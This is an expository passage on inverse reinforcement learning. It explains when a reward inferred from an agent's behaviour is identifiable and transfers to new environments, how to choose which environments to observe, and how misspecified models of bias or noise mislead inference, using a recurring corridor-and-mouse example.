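Without restrictions on the possible rewards, a recovered reward is not guaranteed to predict behaviour when the environment changes. All three standard behavioural models are unable to detect S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between possible next states. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model with this limitation, if the dynamics change in even one state, some rewards that explain the same behaviour in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one.

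They also measure how different such rewards can be, using a distance that ignores potential shaping and S′-redistribution and scales both rewards to the same size. It runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Whatever policy the observer sees, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. This is true however small the change in the dynamics, because the feasible set contains arbitrarily large rewards, and a large enough reward magnifies any difference in probability.

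Their example is a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. Pressing right moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other presses slip in the same way. The following two rewards have the properties they describe:

| Move that results | One reward | Another reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
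| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for pressing right, −1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. Once the floor is dry and every press moves the agent straight, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go from a start to a finish directly or through a halfway state. Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the halfway state and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next step leaves the value of the detour unchanged when γ is 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. When γ is 0.8, the detour is worth 10 more than under the original reward, which may be enough to change the agent's choice. If γ changes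 by less, larger adjustments to the reward will have the same effect.

Restricting rewards to the cells does not remove this problem in the corridor. An agent with reward (0.85, 0, 1) walks from A to C when γ is 0.9, but stays in A when γ is 0.8 because it gives more weight to the step it would spend in B. An agent whose reward is food in C walks to C in both cases.

These theorems describe the worst case, so a particular method need not return one of the bad rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that the result about dynamics no longer applies if rewards can depend only on the state and action, since that leaves nothing to redistribute. They add that the result about discounting can stop holding under tighter restrictions, such as allowing a reward on only one transition. A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and even then it may not help. The penalties for pressing left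 depend only on the state and action, but they still fail when someone swaps the controls.

### Choosing with demonstrations from one environment

An observer who has seen only one environment and has no good reason to restrict the rewards must still decide what an apprentice should do in the next one. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups by how they treat the feasible set. The corridor with a wall between B and C shows how the groups differ. Let x, y and z again be the rewards in A, B and C, each between −1 and 1, and let the apprentice start in A. Going to B and staying there earns 9(y − x) more than staying in A.

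Best-case methods take any feasible reward, plan with it, and succeed if it happens to be the true one. Ng and Russell's linear programme does this after picking a reward by its own criteria. In the corridor, the reward it picks sends the apprentice to B when the penalty λ is between 1.8 and 2, and otherwise makes A and B equally good. The apprentice's behaviour behind the wall therefore depends on λ, which the analyst chose to make the reward simple. Lazzati and Metelli consider best-case methods too optimistic and cite experiments in which these methods failed to generalise.

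Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss. If the apprentice stays in A, the worst feasible reward is (−1, 1, 1), and the loss is 18. If it goes to B, the worst is (0.8, −1, 1), and the loss is 16.2. B is therefore safer than A, and choosing B with probability 0.53 is safer still, with a worst expected loss of about 8.5. The method needs limits on the rewards because the loss grows in proportion to the reward, so without limits every choice would have no upper bound on its loss. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias a particular set of limits introduces, that the method can be overcautious, and that the computation is generally hard.

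Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior over rewards. The best policy is then the optimal one for the mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir noted for a single environment. If all rewards within the limits are equally likely, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour have a mean of about (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50). The apprentice then goes to B, but only because two of these averages differ by 0.05, and another prior could easily reverse their order.

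### A neutral prior and its consequences

As the corridor's eight policies showed, the uniform prior is not neutral between policies. In Lazzati and Metelli's worked example there are two states and two actions. The first action keeps the agent where it is, and the second takes it to the second state, or keeps it there. As γ approaches one, always choosing the first action is optimal when

r(1, first) ≥ r(2, first) ≥ r(2, second)

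where the number is the state. Three independent draws fall in a given order one time in six, so the prior gives this policy a probability of 17 per cent, although there are four policies and a neutral prior would give it 25. The bias can be larger when rewards depend only on the state. In another two-state example, a policy is optimal only if both states have exactly the same reward, so its prior probability is zero.

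Lazzati and Metelli replace the uniform prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same probability in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They bound the state values V and the action disadvantages d instead of the rewards themselves. The mean reward, which they call the centroid, is then simple to calculate, because every feasible reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + d(s, a). Positive and negative values of V are equally likely under the new prior, so V averages to zero and only the average of d remains. For a perfect maximiser, d is zero for the observed action and has the same negative average for every other action. After rescaling and shifting, the centroid is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, in every state it visited. For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is log π(a | s).

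These are the rewards that restate the policy, and an apprentice that plans with them repeats the demonstrated actions wherever it can. In the corridor with swapped controls, it presses right and goes to A. Lazzati and Metelli see the same tendency in simulations on a grid of 100 cells, where the new environment reverses the effect of every arrow. The resulting policy closely resembles one they designed to imitate the expert's use of each action in each state.

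The centroid is easy to estimate, though it may differ from the agent's reward. For a perfect maximiser, the observer only needs to see each state on the agent's path once. If there are ten such states, and each appears in at least half of the demonstrations, a sample-size bound shows that 11 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that log π(a | s) is the reward that Fu and colleagues had warned about. They defend it as the choice that minimises average error when the observer makes no further assumptions. The disagreement is therefore about whether the observer should make further assumptions. An observer who believes that the agent cares about where it is, not which button it presses, has a reason to restrict rewards to states. That observer will predict that the agent goes to C when someone swaps the controls.

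Neutrality between policies is also a questionable aim, because it makes a policy table filled in by coin tosses as likely as any table that leads to a goal. Someone who thinks that agents tend to have simple goals would reject that prior. According to Skalse and Abate, a recovered reward will probably transfer if the true reward is probably simple, the method looks for simple rewards, and all the simple rewards that fit the behaviour agree in the new environment. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) is the only reward with a single 1 that fits an agent pressing right everywhere. This reward gives a clear prediction for swapped controls but none for the wall.

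### From one source environment to one target

Hao and colleagues give guarantees for an observer who has demonstrations from one source environment and wants a good policy for one target environment. The environments share the same states, actions and reward, but may differ in their dynamics, discount factor and level of randomness. The expert is soft-optimal in the source. The observer also has recorded transitions from the target, which don't include rewards and need not come from an expert.

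The source behaviour does not determine one number for each state, so the method first sets those numbers by convention. The analyst chooses a reference rule for acting, called the anchor policy, and specifies its average reward in each state. For example, the analyst may set the reward of one action to zero in every state. Economists use conventions of this kind for the option of buying nothing.

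The obvious procedure, which Hao and colleagues call modular, is to estimate the source reward and then plan with it in the target as though it were exact. A small error ε in the estimated source values then causes an error proportional to ε in the target calculation. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, so that the source estimate can be adjusted to suit the target calculation. The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data the joint procedure cancels the part of the error proportional to ε and leaves terms of order ε². Sampling noise in the recorded transitions still affects both. Hao and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting loss, and their experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment are consistent with this comparison.

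The bounds require the source data to cover the states and actions that a good policy would use in the target. An observer who has only seen a mouse stay in C, for instance, has no data about what to do in A.

A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the reward selected by the convention. Suppose a soft-optimal mouse likes the food in C, and an analyst adopts the convention that pressing right has zero reward in every cell. The only reward that then fits the mouse's behaviour is the table of penalties for pressing left. With perfect data, both procedures will recover that table exactly, and in the corridor with swapped controls both will send the apprentice towards A, away from the food. The convention would be correct for a mouse that gets no reward from pressing right, but the demonstrations cannot show whether that is true of this mouse.

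## Can watching the agent in several environments settle which reward is right?

The agent starts in A, with the wall between B and C in place. If it maximises its reward perfectly and settles in B, then B is worth at least as much to it as A, so y ≥ x. An agent with the reward (0.5, 0, 1), which explained the behaviour in the open corridor, would have stayed in A, so the observer can rule out that reward but not (0, 0.5, 1).

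The open corridor required z ≥ y and x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. With y ≥ x as well, the conditions shrink to

x ≤ y ≤ z

If we set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, the only rewards that remain have the form (0, y, 1), with y anywhere from 0 to 1. The observer now knows the order of the three cells' rewards, but not whether the agent likes food in C (y = 0), avoids a draught in A (y = 1), or both (y in between).

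The same step works for any set of environments. If the agent has one reward throughout, that reward lies in every environment's feasible set, so the observer keeps only the intersection of those sets. For a perfect maximiser, this means adding the inequalities from each new environment to the list. An extra environment either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged. Swapping the controls, for example, would rule out no more rewards for this observer, because going to C is optimal under every cell-based reward that remains.

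The argument assumes that the agent wants the same things in every environment and knows how each one works. A mouse's behaviour may be misleading evidence if the mouse has not yet found the wall or if the building work has frightened it.

### Experiments on a perfect maximiser

To measure y, an experimenter can offer the agent a gamble. She makes A and C inescapable and changes B so that pressing left keeps the agent there and pressing right takes it to A with probability α and to C otherwise. Staying in B earns y per step. The gamble earns 1 − α per step on average, starting one step later. With α set to ½, y is at least ½ if the agent stays and at most ½ if it gambles. Each further experiment can halve the remaining range, so ten experiments can narrow it to less than 0.001.

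Amin and Singh extend this to any number of states, d, for an experimenter who can set the dynamics however she likes. To find the best state, she arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is worth more, and one environment can hold all the pairs. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates, so finding the best state takes about log₂ d experiments, and finding the worst takes as many again. The experimenter then makes those two states inescapable and offers the agent a gamble between them in every other state. One environment can also hold all these gambles, so this stage takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments to measure every reward to within ε, however many states there are.

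The number of experiments needed is of order log(d/ε), or about 21 for d = 100 states and an accuracy of ε = 0.01. These experiments determine the whole reward up to scale and an added constant, provided that the reward is not constant. But the experimenter has to see the agent's full policy each time. She must also be able to send the agent from any state to any other, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic.

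An observer can sometimes change the agent's environment, for example by moving the walls around a mouse. In Amin and Singh's grid example, moving the walls shows that the agent heading for square x also likes square y. In another layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. These distances show how much the agent values y relative to x, because each extra step discounts the reward at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11 must value y at 0.9⁷, or 0.48, of x or more. If it still prefers x at 10 steps to y at 4, then y is worth at most 0.9⁶, or 0.53, of x.

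Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for cases where the experimenter has to choose from a limited range of environments. For each candidate environment, the program finds the policy that would shrink the feasible set least, out of all those the agent might still show there. It picks the environment for which this guaranteed reduction is largest. They prove that the rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to remove almost the same volume of rewards.

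They tested an approximate version on grids of 100 cells, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured error as the largest mistake about any cell's reward. With a single maze, their lowest error was above 5, even after trying 100 mazes and many values of Ng and Russell's penalty λ. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27. The better of two ways of drawing mazes at random had an error of 0.97, almost the whole value of one of the smaller rewards.

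Even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, which feedback from other environments can reduce. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with little effort. Besides demonstrating, the teacher can say which of two trajectories is better, correct a trajectory or stop one early. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow the feasible set of rewards most, because each implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it most, because they can also rank bad trajectories, which a perfect demonstrator never produces. Larian and colleagues use a greedy method that first picks environments whose constraints complement each other, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort. In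 new environments, the resulting rewards led to better behaviour than rewards taught by spreading the same total effort evenly.

### Two environments for a noisy agent

A soft-optimal agent's mistakes carry extra information, so fewer environments may be enough. One environment leaves only V(s), the value of each state to the agent, free. If the agent has the same reward in another environment, the formula for the reward must give the same result in both, for every state and action:

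β log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two environments. The observer knows everything in these equations except the values V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough for the equations to determine the values up to added constants, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. Unlike in Amin and Singh's experiments, an observer who knows β can also recover the reward's scale.

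Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run before anyone has watched the agent. For each action a, let P_a be its matrix of transition probabilities in one environment and P̃_a its matrix in the other. Put the blocks I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P̃_a side by side, and stack the resulting rows for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank

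2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal. For the corridor the required rank is 5.

The open corridor and the corridor with swapped controls pass the test even when the reward can depend on the press as well as the cell. An agent that likes food in C will press left more often after the swap, while one that dislikes pressing left will not. Swapping the controls is therefore very useful to an observer who doesn't know whether only the cells matter, although it was useless to one who already knew that they did.

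The open corridor and the walled one fail as a pair, with a rank of 4. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for pressing right in A and 0.1 for pressing left there, and subtract 0.9 from the reward for pressing left in B. After discounting, the additions are worth 1 in total from A, whatever the agent does there, and the subtraction for entering A cancels them exactly. The agent's behaviour does not change in either corridor, because the wall does not affect which presses lead to A. The wall helped to rank the cells for a perfect maximiser, but it cannot rule out this kind of potential shaping.

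Changing only the discount factor can be enough to settle which reward is right. Suppose a soft-optimal mouse likes the food in C and β is 1. It presses right in C 74 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9, but only 71 per cent when γ is 0.8, because the future counts for less. A mouse with the myopic reward log π(a | s) presses right 74 per cent of the time in both cases, since it has no future reward to discount. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors identify the reward when the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities has rank |S| − 1. The corridor meets this condition too.

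### States the agent cannot influence

Some parts of the world, like the weather or the stock market, change in the same way whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. An agent may enjoy windy days, but it cannot bring them about, so its behaviour will not show that it enjoys them.

It may still be possible to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment. If watching the agent there would reveal nothing new about its reward, every reward that fits the earlier observations gives the right policy there. Rolland and colleagues give another rank test for this condition. In the corridor, an observer who has seen the open and walled versions can predict how a soft-optimal agent will behave in any third version where the same two presses lead to A, but not in general when the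 controls are swapped.

They tried this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction. After four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind, adding more experts did not narrow down the reward any further. The reward was still not identified, but planning with a recovered reward gave the right policy under new wind distributions. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity varied independently of the firm's decisions. The matrix had a rank of 552, but full identification needed 799. Once the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and investment), they could recover all three weights exactly.

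### How different two environments need to be

Two environments can pass the rank test and still leave the reward uncertain in practice, because the test gives only a yes or a no and real observers have only estimates of the agent's policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, two actions and an agent that prefers one of the states. In one environment, both actions have the same effect. In the other, one action in one state has a slightly different effect. The pair passes the test however slight the difference, but the agent's choices are almost random in both environments. The negative of its reward, which favours the other state, explains those choices nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent's actions matter, a policy planned with the negated reward does very badly by the true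 reward.

The paper replaces the rank test with angles. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave a soft-optimal policy the same form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin but usually with more dimensions. Principal angles measure how much two such subspaces differ in direction. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant changes. If the next smallest is large, the subspaces share little else, and an observer with good enough estimates from both environments can recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics. If the largest angle between the old environment's subspace and a new one's is small, a reward learned only in the old environment will transfer to the new one.

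For the corridor with γ at 0.9, compared with four altered versions, the tests give:

| Change to the corridor | Rank (5 needed) | Second-smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Wall between B and C | 4 | 0° |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 5 | 2° |
| Floor that reverses one press in ten | 5 | 5° |
| Controls swapped | 5 | 56° |

Three of the changes pass the rank test, but only swapping the controls gives a large angle. With the other two, an observer would need much more precise estimates of the agent's policy. Cao and colleagues similarly note that their equations may have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the data.

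### What an assumption can replace

Sometimes an observer has only one environment and has to rely on assumptions about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* treats a soft-optimal agent whose reward may change over time, such as an animal that explores, gets thirsty and later goes home. To explain the behaviour with as few reward changes as possible, its algorithm starts at the end of the record, finds the longest stretch that one constant reward can explain, and then repeats this on the part before it. The paper proves that this method gives the minimum number of changes.

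The assumption removes much of the ambiguity, but the algorithm still needs a lot of data. In a test on a grid of 25 cells with five changes of reward, it found about one of them with 200,000 demonstrations and needed 8 million to place all five correctly.

The paper also tries assuming that the reward is always a mixture of a few unknown features. A program given the agent's exact policy in an open grid recovered such a reward. The researchers then used that reward to plan in two other grids, one with blocked passages and one with sticky cells. In both, the resulting policies predicted the agent's behaviour almost as well as the true reward did, and better than the rewards from two other methods. The assumption was correct in this case, because the agent's true reward was a mixture of two features, one for home and one for water.

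### Choosing the next environment

Collecting a demonstration is often harder than changing the environment. A laboratory can easily alter an object's weight, but needs a skilled operator for every new demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore ask which environment from a fixed list an observer should use next. In their set-up, a soft-optimal expert has the same reward in every environment, a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the observer picks an environment, sees one or more demonstrations there and updates the estimated weights. The aim is to minimise an apprentice's largest loss across the listed environments when it plans with the estimated reward.

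The selection rule depends on how much the expert's policy would change if the reward changed in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of the weights. If the policy would change a lot, a few demonstrations reveal a lot about that direction. If it would not change at all, no number of demonstrations will help. The program adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far, and then computes for each listed environment P

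gain(P) = the largest value, over all directions, of (information from P) / (information so far)

The observer chooses the environment with the largest gain. An environment P has a high gain when behaviour there depends strongly on something the earlier demonstrations have barely revealed. The loss from using the current reward in P is at most roughly the gain multiplied by a measure of the remaining error, so the observer goes next to the environment where this guarantee is weakest.

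An observer who sees only the open and walled versions of the corridor learns nothing about extra rewards for leaving A, no matter how many demonstrations they watch. If the list also includes the version with swapped controls, the rule will select it.

This is circular, because the amount of information in an environment depends on the reward the observer is trying to find. The method therefore starts with a warm-up, in which the observer takes the environments in turn until the estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the largest loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, the same rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found for a single environment. The bound grows with the number of independent reward directions that the environments on the list can reveal, but the number of environments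 affects only the length of the warm-up. If the observer instead takes the environments in turn throughout, the corresponding bound does grow with the length of the list, because the observer keeps returning to environments that reveal nothing new.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term:

loss ≤ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (a constant) × g⊥ × B²

B is the largest size the weights may have, and g⊥ measures how much the expert's behaviour in the new environment depends on reward directions that no listed environment reveals. Changing the list can reduce this bias, but collecting more demonstrations or selecting better from the same list cannot. If everything that matters in the new environment also matters somewhere on the list, g⊥ is zero and the bias disappears. The factor B² is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that transfer cannot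 be guaranteed when rewards can be arbitrarily large.

### Tests in random worlds and mazes

Villin and colleagues first used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten environments, and the observer saw one demonstration of 100 steps per round. In "uniformly diverse" lists, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair of environments. In "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some pairs were much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100:

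| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choosing where the current reward should do worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

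In both columns, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. When the list was uniformly diverse, learning from several environments made a large difference, and how the observer chose among them hardly mattered. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, taking environments in turn was barely better than copying, while active selection reduced the worst loss by more than a third. Active selection concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the one that resembled them least.

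The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. It took up a third of the demonstrations in these tests, and the loss on the listed environments rose steadily as that share increased. Villin and colleagues suspect that active selection covers the unexplored directions early even without the warm-up.

They then built lists of 100 mazes with 49 cells each. The expert earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. They also tried choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations. This had worked almost as well in the random environments, but in the mazes it was worse than taking them in turn.

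Active selection often chose mazes where walls cut the expert off from every goal, as they did in about a third of the mazes. If the rest of such a maze is open, a soft-optimal expert with no goal to reach moves completely at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. The observer learns nothing about the goals from such a maze, but can rule out hidden rewards in many other cells at once.

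The walled corridor is a small unsolvable maze of this kind. With β at 1, a soft-optimal mouse that likes only the food in C presses left and right equally often in A and B, because it cannot reach the food. If its reward were (0, 0.5, 1), it would press right about 61 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the cell can conclude that x = y if the mouse presses left and right equally often. The perfect maximiser that settled in B revealed only that y ≥ x, because it might have settled there even with no preference between A and B.

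All of these tests used small worlds in which a computer can list every state and find the expert's policy exactly. The experts were simulated, and the program was given their level of randomness and the features of the reward. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every environment on the list, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using a neural network to learn the features and applying the selection rule to its last layer, but they leave this to future work.

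## What if the agent does not choose in the way the method assumes?

A mouse with rewards of 0.5 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C starts in A, in the open corridor with γ at 0.9. It plans perfectly but wrongly believes that a wall stands between B and C, so it stays in A and earns 5 in total, although walking to C would earn 8.6. For a mouse that knows the corridor, staying is optimal only if its rewards (x, y, z) satisfy x ≥ 0.1y + 0.9z. An observer who assumes that this mouse knows the corridor, and that B is worth nothing, will therefore conclude that A is worth at least 0.9 times as much as C, when it is worth only half as much.

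A difference between the behavioural model and the way the agent really chooses is called misspecification. The feasible set contains the true reward when the model is right, though the set may be large, but not when the model is misspecified. Watching the mouse for longer then only makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

### A bias that looks like a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its inconsistency over time. The inconsistent agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice, and a doughnut is worth 6. She passes the doughnut shop two steps before she reaches the café.

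| Steps to the doughnut shop | Present value of the doughnut | Present value of the café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Alice sets out for the café, but when she is one step from the doughnut shop, she goes in instead. An agent with an ordinary discount factor would never do this, because the café meal would be worth 10γ²/6 times as much as the doughnut at every distance. An observer whose model allows only ordinary discounting and random mistakes will treat her choice as evidence that she prefers doughnuts.

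Alice's route suggests that she did not set out to get a doughnut. On the map that Evans and colleagues used, a second doughnut shop is nearer to her starting point, and she would have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along. They call Alice naive because she does not foresee that she will give in to temptation. A sophisticated agent, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

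The program computes the posterior probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the long route only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so most people might not agree.

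An agent may also act on a false belief. Beth's long route leads past a noodle shop, which was closed in a second experiment. She might have taken this route to avoid the doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed. The program and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible explanations. But their agreement does not show that either was right about the agent, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards.

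They also describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### Planners and rewards

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer the biases and the reward together, without choosing in advance. They use the word planner for whatever turns a reward into behaviour. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy

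π = p(R)

so all the agent's rationality and all its biases are in p. The observer sees only π. For the mouse that always presses right, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its return | 1 in C, 0 elsewhere | The mouse wants to be in C |
| Minimises its return | −1 in C, 0 elsewhere | The mouse hates C and always does the worst thing for itself |
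| Presses right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The mouse wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for right, 0 for left | The mouse likes pressing right |

Any other reward also fits the behaviour if the observer combines it with the planner that always presses right. Changing the environment does not identify the mouse's reward, because a maximiser with reward R and a minimiser with reward −R behave identically in every environment. Someone who wants to help the mouse would have reason to carry it to C if it is maximising R, but to keep it away from C if it is minimising −R.

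A helper that assumes nothing about the planner can only guess at the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the corridor, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a start in A, the largest possible loss is 18. If the helper tosses a coin to choose between staying in A and going to C, its worst expected loss is 9, the lowest any policy can achieve.

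Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and argue in four steps that this does not help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and this takes only one short instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
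2. Another short instruction turns a description of the policy into a planner that always follows it, which goes with a reward of zero. This pair is therefore among the shortest. The same is true of the greedy planner with the reward that restates the policy.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction to any pair, so the right pair and its negative have nearly the same length.
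4. A pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of a human being is probably much longer than the shortest ones.

The robot on the grid of 10,000 cells illustrates the first three steps. Its policy takes 20,000 bits to write as a table, while the planner and the goal together take 2,014 bits if the observer has the map. But the policy can also be described as "run this planner on this goal and do what it returns", which takes hardly more than 2,014 bits. The pair with no goal can use that description as its planner.

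For the fourth step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account of human bias has to contain a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, even though judgements of rationality vary between cultures and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. None of this information is in the policy, so it adds to the length of the pair.

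### What the argument proves

The first three steps are theorems, as long as the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the code "0", but they would already have to know the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fourth step is a conjecture.

Two pairs of "nearly the same length" can still have very different prior probabilities. If each extra bit halves the probability, a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. In principle, a simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour the right pair over its negative. But a program that minimises is as easy to write as one that maximises, so any such advantage would come from an arbitrary choice of programming language. Whether the prior gives more probability to the planner without a goal depends on the fourth step. The reasonable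 pair is about as short as any other for the robot on the grid, but it may be far longer for a person with hundreds of biases.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising computing time makes no difference to the fixed planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the extreme pairs, but an observer could still use one bad explanation in half the states and another in the rest.

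People infer what others want every day and often agree with each other, so the argument does not show that such inference is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, rules out the minimiser.

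Evidence from inside the agent could also help. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's very confident bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards here are exact negatives of each other. If she were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and it is difficult to work out what the corresponding signals in a brain stand for.

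Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, sees modelling mistakes as the main difficulty. An account of how people decide does not by itself separate the "good" part of their decisions from the "bad" part. He recommends that researchers concentrate on this problem and on finding a policy better than the one they observe. The two tasks are closely linked, because a program can copy people without a theory of their errors, but to do better than they do it needs a way to identify which of their actions to change. If it treats a mistake as a preference, it will pursue the mistake more efficiently than they did.

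### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate expect every practical model of people to be wrong somewhere, so they ask how much error is tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives exact conditions. When the agent follows a different behavioural model from the one the method assumes, the method returns a reward that would produce the observed policy if the assumed model were right. The mismatch is tolerable if this reward always agrees with the true one, either about which policies are best or about the ranking of all policies.

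| Assumed model | Agents it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Agents it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Softmax agents with a different α |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Soft-optimal agents with a different β |

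A mouse that likes the food in C might press the better button 60 per cent of the time in every cell, however much better that button is. An analyst who assumes the softmax rule with α at 1 will infer that a wrong press loses log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in value in every cell. The true losses are 0.81 in A, 1.71 in B and 0.90 in C. Pressing right is still optimal everywhere under the recovered reward, but a mistake in B appears no worse than a mistake in A. Assuming the wrong kind of noise therefore does limited damage. Alice's bias does more, because outside the doughnut shop she usually takes the action that is worse by her own undiscounted values.

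Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow an error of up to ε instead of requiring exact agreement, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in their results on transfer. For both noisy models, the condition for keeping the error within ε is that the agent acts exactly as the assumed model would with some reward within ε of the agent's own. Alice may act like an ordinary agent who loves doughnuts, but she does not meet this condition because that agent's reward is far from hers.

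### A slightly wrong discount factor

In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that assuming the wrong discount factor or dynamics can change which policies are optimal under the recovered reward. A year later, they proved that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

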